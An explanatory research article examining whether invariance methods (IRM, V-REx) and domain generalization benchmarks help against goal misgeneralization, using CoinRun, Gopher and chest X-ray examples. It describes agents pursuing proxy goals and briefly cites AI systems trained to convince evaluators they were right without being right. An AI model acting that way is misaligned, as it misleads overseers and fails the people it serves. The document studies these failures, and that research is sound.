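# Whether Domain Generalization and Invariance Methods Mitigate Goal Misgeneralization

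## What is goal misgeneralization, and why look to domain generalization for a remedy?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent stays competent in situations it never met in training but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin on the way. A DeepMind team repeated the experiment, and the videos on its companion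 site for *Goal Misgeneralization* show an agent that dodges monsters as well as before, reaches the end of the level and stays there until time runs out, with a reward of zero.

Reaching the coin is the *intended goal*, the one the designer rewards. Running to the right is a *proxy goal*, one that earns nearly the same reward in training but not elsewhere. "Running to the right" is a guess about what the agent learned, since "running to the wall" would explain the same behaviour. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times that it got there. But the critic, the part of the training system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So two parts of the same system had learned different proxies.

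### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization, roughly, as what happens when an agent trained on one reward earns little of it in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. Whether an agent "appears to optimize" a reward is hard to judge, so they offer a statistical test of whether its path is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by a fixed rule without one. On scripted paths in a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable beyond toy settings. In practice, people judge by eye, looking for an agent that seems skilful but scores badly, and for a plausible proxy goal that explains where it went.

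Goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to give the agent skills that carry over, because agents that see too little variety tend to memorize sequences of moves, which fail as soon as anything changes. There must also be a proxy goal that correlates with the reward in training but not afterwards. Both conditions are easy to meet, since almost any real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. An agent could still learn to fetch the coin under these conditions. Which goal it learns depends on the learning method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour proxies that rest on simpler features or are achieved more often than the intended goal. Predicting which goal an agent will learn is still a research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation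 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it with agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested on more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

Goal misgeneralization differs from a capability failure, in which an agent's skills no longer transfer. The slides for the conference talk by Langosco and colleagues include an example from CoinRun, where changing the contrast of the image corrupts what the agent sees. An agent that fails this way can cause accidents, but they think an agent with intact skills and the wrong goal might be more dangerous because it can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes.

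The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, imagine an agent that plans with two learned components, a model of how the world responds to its actions and a model of the reward. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is systematically wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal. They conclude that measures which normally improve generalization "may be ineffective or harmful" in this case. The warning seems fair for remedies borrowed from research on classifiers, where a single accuracy figure usually combines the two kinds of failure.

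The reward in CoinRun was also correct. Unintended behaviour scores well on a misspecified reward as written, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores badly on the reward it was trained with. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the coin as its example of misgeneralization. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. Rewriting the reward function would therefore not have helped the CoinRun agent, because the function already rewarded only coins. Training never included a level where that made a difference.

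Goal misgeneralization can also occur outside video games, and even without a reward. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which the language model Gopher had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the values of the unknowns. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when there were none, it still asked a redundant question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The ten examples were equally consistent with "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first", and Gopher followed the second.

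### The same problem in classifiers

Researchers had seen much the same thing in classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. They scored the network by the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

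Much of that first figure had little to do with lungs, since ranking the X-rays by hospital alone already scores 0.861. The hospital is easy to identify from the image. A second network, trained only to do this, was right more than 99.9% of the time for the two hospital systems used in training, helped by cues such as a metal token that technicians place on the patient. When tested within a single system, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

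To check the explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled new training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there, but chance doesn't plausibly explain a gap that large.

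Most of the vocabulary of the remedies fits this example:

- A *domain* is one labelled source of training data, here a hospital system. Papers on invariance call it an environment.
- A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use, such as the move to Indiana.
- *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training: pool all the data and minimize the average error.
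- A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in use, like the one between hospital and pneumonia.

*Domain generalization* is the attempt to learn from several training domains how to do well in a new one from which no data is available. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that this is impossible without assuming that some statistical relation stays the same from the training domains to the new one. *Invariance methods* look for that relation by favouring features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed the best-known of these methods in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They object to pooling data from different domains because it discards information about which correlations are stable across them.

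The X-ray network is similar to the CoinRun agent, with pneumonia corresponding to the coin and the hospital to the right-hand end of the level. Both systems did well on new examples of the kind they had trained on, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

The parallel has limits. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) says that work on goal misgeneralization concerns shortcut reward functions rather than shortcuts in behaviour. An agent that has learned the wrong reward function can use all its skills to maximize it. In practice, the X-rays also came with a record of which hospital took them, whereas CoinRun's levels all come from one generator and aren't already divided into domains.

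### Complete correlations, and correlations with exceptions

The two cases also differ in whether the training data contains exceptions to the shortcut, and this determines which remedies could work. The link between hospital and pneumonia had exceptions. The NIH data included 1,353 X-rays with pneumonia, and nearly two thirds of Mount Sinai's X-rays had none. A network that predicted pneumonia from the hospital alone would get many of these wrong, so the training data contained evidence against the shortcut. Invariance methods rely on exceptions of this kind. In a thought experiment from Arjovsky and colleagues, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Green is a good predictor of cows in both countries, but its strength varies, and an invariance method can use that variation to identify it as spurious.

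In every CoinRun training level, running right led to the coin. This is a *complete correlation*, a term from Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which describes labels as completely correlated with a spurious feature when a classifier can reach zero error by using that feature alone. The data then gives no grounds for preferring one feature to the other, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. Sorting the levels into domains wouldn't help either, because running right is rewarded equally in all of them. Which feature the model learns then depends only on its inductive bias. In neural networks, that bias tends to favour the simple concept over the true causal one, which *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) calls simplicity bias.

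One maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how arbitrary the outcome can be. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and nothing in training indicated which.

Exceptions don't guarantee a good result, though. In another of their environments, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. They trained it with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good but imperfect stand-in for opening chests. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

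Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise. A *distinguishing situation* is one where pursuing the proxy goal and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle. Under a complete correlation, training contains no such situations. Now suppose they make up a share α of training, and that training, being imperfect, may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This is because a policy that fails in 1% of levels loses at most 0.01 of average reward, which may be too small a loss for training to correct. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends, as before, on the inductive bias.

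### What each remedy needs

Using invariance methods on agents was suggested from the start. Langosco and colleagues remark in their related work section that learning invariant predictors across diverse training environments "might help" a model learn the true cause of its reward, but they didn't test this. They instead tested *training diversity*, meaning variety in the training environments and in particular the share of distinguishing situations. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. The 100,000 different layouts had not been enough because they didn't vary the coin's placement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who also rely on training in distinguishing situations, explain that the designer needn't know the proxy goal in advance, but must be able to train in such situations once they turn up, and the reward has to be correct there.

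Lee and colleagues propose *hypothesis diversification* for data that never separates the two goals. They train several models that fit the labelled data equally well but disagree on unlabelled data from the new setting. If the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, one model might learn to sort by animal and another by background. *Disambiguation* then selects one of the models, and the label of a single picture of a cow in the desert would be enough. A person could also choose by looking at which part of the image each model relies on.

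| Remedy | Extra information it needs | What that would mean in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance methods | Domain labels, and a spurious correlation whose strength varies between domains | Groups of levels that differ in how often the coin is at the end |
| Training diversity | Distinguishing situations, with correct reward in them | Some training levels with the coin elsewhere, and the reward still on the coin |
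| Hypothesis diversification with disambiguation | Unlabelled data from the new setting, plus a few labels or a human choice | Unrewarded levels with the coin elsewhere, and someone to pick the right behaviour |

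## How does invariant risk minimization work, and can it pick out the intended goal?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) divides a classifier into a *representation*, which turns an input such as a photograph into a set of features, and a simpler classifier on top, which turns those features into a prediction. IRM searches for a representation for which the same top classifier is the best possible in every training domain. If the representation keeps the green background of the cow pictures, the best top classifier differs between the two countries, because green goes with cows at different rates. If it keeps only the shape of the animal, the best top classifier should be the same in both.

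Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables. X₁ is a cause of the target Y, which equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is an effect of Y, equal to Y plus separate noise. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. A least-squares fit of Y to both X₁ and X₂ gives them weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. X₂ predicts Y better in training, but a predictor that relies on it fails when something alters X₂ without altering Y. A fit to X₁ alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in both domains. IRM searches for this kind of stability, but it must require accuracy too, since a representation that discards everything is also perfectly stable.

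### The objective and its practical version

Let e stand for a training domain, Φ for the representation, w for the classifier on top, and Rₑ for the *risk*, meaning the average error in domain e. The full objective is:

Invariant risk minimization chooses a representation Φ and a classifier w to minimize the total risk Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), on the condition that no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w in any training domain e.

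Here w∘Φ means "apply Φ, then w", and Σₑ sums the error over the training domains. Minimizing this sum alone is ordinary training (ERM), and IRM adds the condition. For the usual measures of error, the condition means that inputs with the same features have the same average label in every domain where those features occur.

The problem has two levels, because checking a single candidate Φ means solving a separate training problem in each domain. That is too slow for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty and call the result IRMv1:

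> Minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is the number 1. Fixing w at 1 is possible because Φ can absorb any rescaling of w. The slope measures how the error in domain e would change if all the predictions were scaled up or down a little. If scaling them up would help in one domain and hurt in another, no single w is best in both, and the penalty is positive. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and at λ = 0, IRMv1 is ordinary training.

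A simpler relative is V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, drop the representation and the slope, and penalize differences between the risks themselves:

> Minimize Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ).

Var is the variance of the risks over the m training domains, and β has the same role as λ. The idea is that a predictor that relies on an unstable feature makes more errors in some domains than in others. V-REx therefore makes the risks more equal, even if that means making the predictor worse in the domains where it does best.

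Equal risk differs from invariance, because even the right predictor makes more errors in a domain with noisier labels. In a three-variable example like the one above, Krueger and colleagues find that V-REx puts all the weight on X₂, the effect, when only the noise in Y changes between domains. IRM handles that case well, but V-REx does better when the mix of inputs also differs between domains.

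### Coloured MNIST

The standard demonstration of IRM is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. They flip a quarter of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognizes every digit is right only 75% of the time. Then they colour each image red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

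| Predictor | Accuracy over the two training domains | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (ideal) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (ideal) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM selects colour because colour predicts the labels better in training, so the penalty has to outweigh colour's lower risk. In a small example, the labels are +1 and −1, and risk is half the squared error. The best rule that uses only colour outputs 0.7 or −0.7. Its risk is 0.185 in the 90% domain and 0.325 in the 80% domain, for a total of 0.51. The best rule that uses only shape outputs 0.5 or −0.5, and its risk is 0.375 in each domain, for a total of 0.75. But the colour rule's outputs are too small for the 90% domain and too large for the 80% domain, so its slopes are −0.07 and +0.07, while the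 shape rule's are zero. The squares of the colour rule's slopes sum to about 0.01, so the shape rule has the lower total of risk plus penalty once λ exceeds roughly 24. For V-REx, β has to exceed about 49.

The table makes both methods look better than they are. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings by looking at accuracy in the test domain and chose ERM's arbitrarily. V-REx reused IRM's settings. When Kamath and colleagues drew settings at random for IRMv1 and ERM, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test error. But when they chose among the IRMv1 networks by training objective, the only legitimate criterion, the chosen network did notably worse in the test domain than always answering zero. Krueger and colleagues also made versions of the task in which the mix of digits or colours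 differed between domains. With a large difference, none of IRM's 340 random settings beat guessing, while between 2% and 24% of V-REx's did.

Timing also matters. Krueger and colleagues got the best results by increasing the penalty after about 100 passes through the data. If the penalty is increased too early, the network hasn't learned useful features and is pushed towards a constant answer. If it is increased too late, the network has begun to memorize individual images. ERM's 87.4% is already a sign of memorization, because colour and shape can't give more than 85% accuracy on this task. They also found that a network trained long enough by ERM alone drives both penalties towards zero because it fits nearly every training image, so a low penalty at that stage is no evidence that the network ignores colour.

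### The same objective in CoinRun

IRM was designed for predictors, so applying it to CoinRun requires framing the task as prediction. A model could predict whether the agent earned its reward in a level from two features: whether the agent touched the coin and whether it reached the right-hand end.

Suppose the coin is at the end of every level in every domain. "Touch the coin" and "reach the end" then both predict the reward perfectly. Both have zero risk, zero slope and zero variance of risk across domains, so IRMv1 and V-REx give them the same score at any value of λ or β. The two goals are equally invariant however many domains of this kind there are, so no invariance method of this type can tell them apart when they are completely correlated.

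If the coin is away from the end in 2% of the levels in each of two domains, reaching the end brings the reward 98% of the time in both, leaving aside agents that bump into the coin by accident. Because this relation is the same in both domains, the penalty is still zero for a predictor that outputs 0.98 whenever the agent reaches the end. Only the ordinary error term pushes the predictor towards using the coin, because the coin predicts the reward without exception.

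The penalty starts to matter if the coin moves in 0% of levels in one domain and 4% in the other. A predictor that always outputs 0.98 at the end of the level is then slightly too low in the first domain and slightly too high in the second. With rewards scaled to 1 and risk again measured as half the squared error, its ordinary error summed over the two domains is about 0.02, and its squared slopes sum to about 0.0008. At λ = 1,000 the penalty is 0.77, roughly forty times the error, while the coin predictor's error and penalty are both zero.

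So the penalty can greatly magnify the effect of a rare exception. But ordinary training can learn from the same exception, and in CoinRun both the training loss and the penalty favour the coin, because the coin always predicts the reward. If the domains are equally large, the coin is moved in 2% of all levels, the share at which Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement with ordinary training alone. In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, a quarter of the labels are wrong, which makes the intended feature a worse predictor than the proxy in training. Ordinary training therefore favours the proxy, and the penalty has to counteract it.

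The papers that proposed these methods make much the same point in general terms. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue in which two students conclude that ERM is especially useful when some available predictor makes no errors, although ERM may need data from many domains. Krueger and colleagues don't expect IRM to improve on ERM when domains differ only in which inputs occur, because the relation between the full input and the label stays the same, so the full input is already an invariant representation. CoinRun fits both descriptions, since the same rule determines reward from the game state in every level.

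IRM could therefore help only in a fairly narrow range of cases. Training must contain exceptions to the proxy, the exceptions must be more common in some domains than in others, and ordinary training must still produce an agent that follows the proxy. The last condition can hold either because the reward is so noisy that the proxy predicts it better than the intended goal does, as in Coloured MNIST, or because the exceptions are too rare for an imperfect training process to correct the agent, the case described by Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in a maze, where an agent kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was only somewhere near it.

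In this second case, a large λ might penalize the proxy enough for the network to stop relying on it. This is a guess from the formula, and it assumes that the network hasn't already memorized the exceptions. It also assumes that the designer has no easier option, but a designer who can move 4% of the coins in a level generator can probably move 20%, which would give ordinary training plenty of exceptions to learn from. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough. IRM seems better suited to collected data than to generated levels, because researchers can't change a hospital's patients the way they can change a level.

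### How many domains are enough?

Invariant risk minimization may have too few training domains to work. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models that requires more than d − r + d/r domains, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent features the representation keeps. The domains must also differ in sufficiently varied ways. With 100 dimensions and 50 features, the guarantee requires more than 52 domains. They call this result pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments.

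*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a more precise count of the training domains IRM needs and shows how it fails with fewer. In the paper's model, each input mixes invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every domain, with environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between domains. The analysis assumes unlimited data from every domain, so any failure comes from the objective. If the mixing is linear, the ideal invariant predictor is the best solution of IRM if and only if there are more domains than environmental features.

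A learner can blend several unstable, or environmental, features into one that looks stable, for instance by using a feature that is stronger in the first domain to offset another that is stronger in the second. The blend must satisfy one equation per domain and has one unknown per environmental feature, so a solution generally exists when there are at least as many environmental features as domains. The blend then meets IRM's condition for invariance, and IRM's objective favors it because it carries extra information about the training labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, when the environmental features are informative enough, a predictor using only those features can satisfy IRM's condition and still beat the ideal invariant predictor on the training domains. They expect complex data to have far more environmental features than domains.

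V-REx also needs many domains. Krueger and colleagues' theorem for V-REx covers linear models and requires three different interventions on every input variable, each setting the variable to a fixed value.

Kamath and colleagues find that far fewer domains can suffice. They consider inputs and labels with finitely many possible values, and a family of domains that varies smoothly, such as copies of Coloured MNIST with different rates of agreement between colour and label. For the full IRM objective, almost any two distinct domains are then enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family. This result requires the family to be analytic, a strong form of smoothness. If the family is merely continuous, even infinitely many training domains may be too few, because the family can behave differently outside the range seen in training.

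These results are consistent. Kamath and colleagues allow any function as the top classifier, so the relation between features and label has to match across domains at every value of the features, which leaves less room for blends than a linear classifier does. Coloured MNIST also has only one spurious feature, so its two domains would be enough to meet Rosenfeld and colleagues' requirement. A CoinRun agent could rely on a direction, a wall or a position, and nobody has a list of the candidates in advance. Neither paper's required number of domains applies when the domains are identical with respect to the proxy.

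### Where the practical version departs from the ideal

The positive result for two domains holds for the full IRM objective. IRMv1 imposes a much weaker condition, and Kamath and colleagues found that it can do worse than ERM on a slightly changed version of Coloured MNIST. They reduced each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape mismatches the label 10% of the time, while colour mismatches it 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. Shape is now the stronger signal, which should make the problem easier. In a test domain where colour mismatches the label 90% of the time, the risk is 0.18 for the full IRM objective, 0.28 for ERM, and 0.38 for the version that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows.

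The slope in IRMv1 is a single number for each domain, and it measures only whether the predictions are too strong or too weak overall. A predictor can be overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, and these errors can cancel. For one predictor that mixes shape and colour, they cancel in every domain of the family, and its training risk is lower than that of shape alone. Adding more domains doesn't rule out this predictor as long as colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each of them. With real networks on real images, the result was milder, and IRMv1 and ERM did about equally badly.

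Small sampling errors can also make IRMv1 fail. Kamath and colleagues took three domains on which the idealized version of IRMv1 works, and shifted the rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. The only acceptable solution left was to output zero for every input. A moderate λ tolerates small discrepancies, but there is no known principle for choosing it. In CoinRun, the useful difference between domains might be only a few percentage points, which would make it hard to distinguish from sampling error.

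### When the learner can recognize the domain

The result is worse for nonlinear models, where Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can look invariant in training and still fail in a distant test domain. Their predictor uses only the invariant features inside a ball around each training domain's typical environmental features, and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. Almost all the training data lies inside these balls, so the penalty is tiny. In a test domain far enough away, almost all the data lies outside them. If the environmental features there point strongly enough the other way, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time, up to a small error term. The same construction works against V-REx and similar methods.

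The proof shows that a bad solution exists and scores nearly as well as possible, but not that training would find such a contrived predictor. Still, the objective alone can't rule it out unless the training domains roughly cover the possible ones, and in that case Rosenfeld and colleagues would expect ERM to do just as well.

The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues suggests a much less contrived version. With each hospital system as a domain, IRM could fail even though the data contains exceptions to the shortcut. IRM's condition compares average labels only for features that occur in both domains, and scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH never carry each other's marks. A single top classifier could therefore identify the hospital system from the image, assume a high rate of pneumonia for one and a low rate for the other, and be optimal in both. This would satisfy IRM's condition and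 lower its error term.

Kamath and colleagues cite a related result, that IRM can beat ERM only if the inputs from different domains overlap substantially. V-REx would detect that the risks differ between the hospitals, but they would probably also differ for a model that relied on the lungs, because the disease is so much rarer at one hospital. For IRM to work here, each domain would have to contain scans from both hospitals, with the rates of pneumonia varying across domains. Coloured MNIST already has this kind of mixing, because both colours appear in every domain.

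### Repairs and newer theory

Some of these faults are specific to IRMv1 and can be repaired. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a counterpart called MRI-v1 and compares it with IRMv1 on two versions of Coloured MNIST, using two optimizers for each. On the easier version, a model that ignores colour by design has a test risk of 0.24, and ERM has 0.73. IRMv1 scored 0.69 with one optimizer, the same as a predictor that gives both labels even odds, and 0.47 with the other. MRI-v1 scored 0.40 and 0.29. On the harder version, MRI-v1 did only slightly better than IRMv1, scoring 0.66 and 0.64 against 0.69 with both optimizers. Some of IRM's early problems evidently came from the optimization and the form of the penalty.

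*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proposes another repair, for training domains that are too similar. Its simulations define each domain by a single parameter and compare the pairs 0.2 and 2, 0.2 and 1, and 0.2 and 0.6. As the two values get closer, the spurious feature looks more invariant and the true one becomes harder to identify. Extrapolating beyond the observed domains might exaggerate a small difference between them, but it can't help if the coin is always at the end of the level, because then there is no difference to exaggerate.

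Recent theoretical work has shifted its focus from the number of domains to how much they differ and how much data each contains. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls IRM "doubly underspecified" because the learner sees only some of the domains and only finitely many examples from each. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, cites some studies finding that more domains generally improve generalization and others finding that a few suffice if they differ enough. Zheng's own bound on the number of examples per domain is doubtful, because the proof assumes that one rule fitted to all the domains has an average training error no higher than that of separate rules fitted to each, when in fact its error is at least as high.

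Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more useful formula in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. They study features whose distribution changes with the label, and find that recovering the invariant features becomes possible around a threshold number of examples per domain. This threshold is proportional to k(d − k)/(Eγ²), where d is the number of dimensions, k is how many of them are invariant, E is the number of domains and γ measures how far apart the domains are. The number of examples needed per domain therefore halves if E doubles and quadruples if γ halves.

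They also show that computation may be an obstacle, as well as data. For some problems with a single invariant direction, an exhaustive search finds it from a reasonable number of examples, but under a standard type of hardness assumption no efficient algorithm can. The original CoinRun levels correspond to γ = 0 for the coin and the end of the level, so the number of examples required by the formula grows without limit.

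## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training on standard benchmarks?

Invariance methods mostly don't beat ordinary training (ERM) on standard benchmarks. Papers on domain generalization had reported gains over ERM for years, but each used its own datasets, network and way of choosing settings, which some never explained. The turning point was DomainBed, a testbed in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same network and the same amount of tuning. ERM did about as well as any other method.

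### DomainBed

The published version covers fourteen methods, including ERM, IRM and V-REx, and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets, Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are synthetic. In Rotated MNIST, the domains differ in the angle of the digits. The other five datasets contain real images. In PACS, for example, the domains are paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. In Terra Incognita, the domains are places where automatic cameras photograph wild animals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain of a dataset, trained on the rest, and measured accuracy on the hidden domain. They repeated this for every domain.

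Each method got 20 random draws of its settings for each hidden domain, including settings that all methods share, such as the learning rate. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, which meant training 58,000 networks. These are the average accuracies over the seven datasets, in percent:

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
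| Held-back data from the training domains | 66.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.2 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
| Data from the test domain | 68.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 69.2 |

CORAL, the best alternative to ordinary training, pushes the network's features towards the same mean and covariance in every training domain. It does this without using the labels, so it isn't an invariance method in the strict sense.

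Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that no method beat ERM by more than one point, however they chose the settings. Their own figures don't quite support this, because CORAL is 1.8 points ahead in the second row. They found no statistically significant gain over ERM, though three repetitions give little power to detect a gain of a point or two.

Nearly all of IRM's deficit in the averages comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ERM 40.9% with settings chosen on the training domains. Over the other six datasets, ERM and V-REx both average about 70.9% and IRM 70.6%. Such ties are easy to get because most of the methods have settings that make them behave like ERM, such as a very small penalty in IRM.

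The same study found that the choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-18, an image network common in earlier papers, with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points. This helps explain why the study's ERM averaged 81.9% on four datasets with published results, against an average of 81.6% for the best earlier method on each dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that some of those methods might overtake ERM again with the same improvements, and that a negative result holds only for the setting tested.

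### How to choose the settings

IRM needs a value for λ, the weight of its penalty, and the result depends heavily on it. Ordinarily, one would choose such a setting by checking accuracy on held-back data that resembles the data the model will meet in use. Domain generalization rules this out by definition. DomainBed includes three substitutes:

- *Training-domain validation* holds back part of each training domain and keeps the model that does best on it. This assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
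- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains on all but one of the training domains, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each. It assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains roughly as they differ from one another.
- *Test-domain validation* uses labelled data from the new domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and say that it isn't a valid way to benchmark, but it gives an idea of how much better selection might help.

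Coloured MNIST shows why the choice of validation data matters when the link between colour and label is reversed in the test domain. On data held back from the two training domains, a network that uses only colour is 85% accurate, while one that uses only shape is 75% accurate. Training-domain validation therefore rejects the networks that IRM has successfully trained to ignore colour. Validating on each training domain in turn, after training on the other, doesn't help, because colour still predicts the label correctly in 80% or 90% of cases in the domain left out.

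On Coloured MNIST, IRM clearly beats ERM only with test-domain validation, scoring 67.7% against 57.8%. With training-domain validation, IRM gets 52.0% and ERM 51.5%. With leave-one-domain-out validation, they get 40.3% and 36.7%, a gap smaller than the standard error of IRM's score. Each score is an average over the three domains, each held out in turn. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that standard methods do badly only in the reversed domain, so most of IRM's ten-point lead presumably comes from that domain.

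IRM's best-known success depends on labels from the new domain, which the method is supposed to work without. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe choosing settings as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Any rule for choosing λ assumes something about how the new domain relates to the old ones, and supplying that assumption was meant to be the method's contribution. They conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

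Setting aside an extra domain for choosing settings does not reliably solve the problem. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) tested this on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of lymph node tissue images from five hospitals, using three hospitals for training, one for validation and one for testing. They found essentially no correlation between a model's accuracy at the validation hospital and at the test hospital. On a version of Coloured MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.98 depending on the training method. An extra domain evidently helps only if it differs from the training data in the same way the test domain does.

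### Did later benchmarks agree?

The datasets in DomainBed are somewhat artificial. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, with data such as satellite images and the Camelyon17 tissue slides. Its results are consistent with DomainBed's. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that large performance gaps remained on the ten WILDS datasets even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks.

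Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, tried to explain why the methods had so little effect. They divide distribution shift into two kinds. *Diversity shift* comes from features that occur in only one of the two settings, such as the brush strokes of a painting when all the training images are photographs. *Correlation shift* comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels, such as colour in Coloured MNIST. Let p stand for the training distribution, q for the test distribution, y for the label and z for the features that don't determine the label. The definitions are:

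> Diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one of the two settings.
>
> Correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values of z that occur in both.

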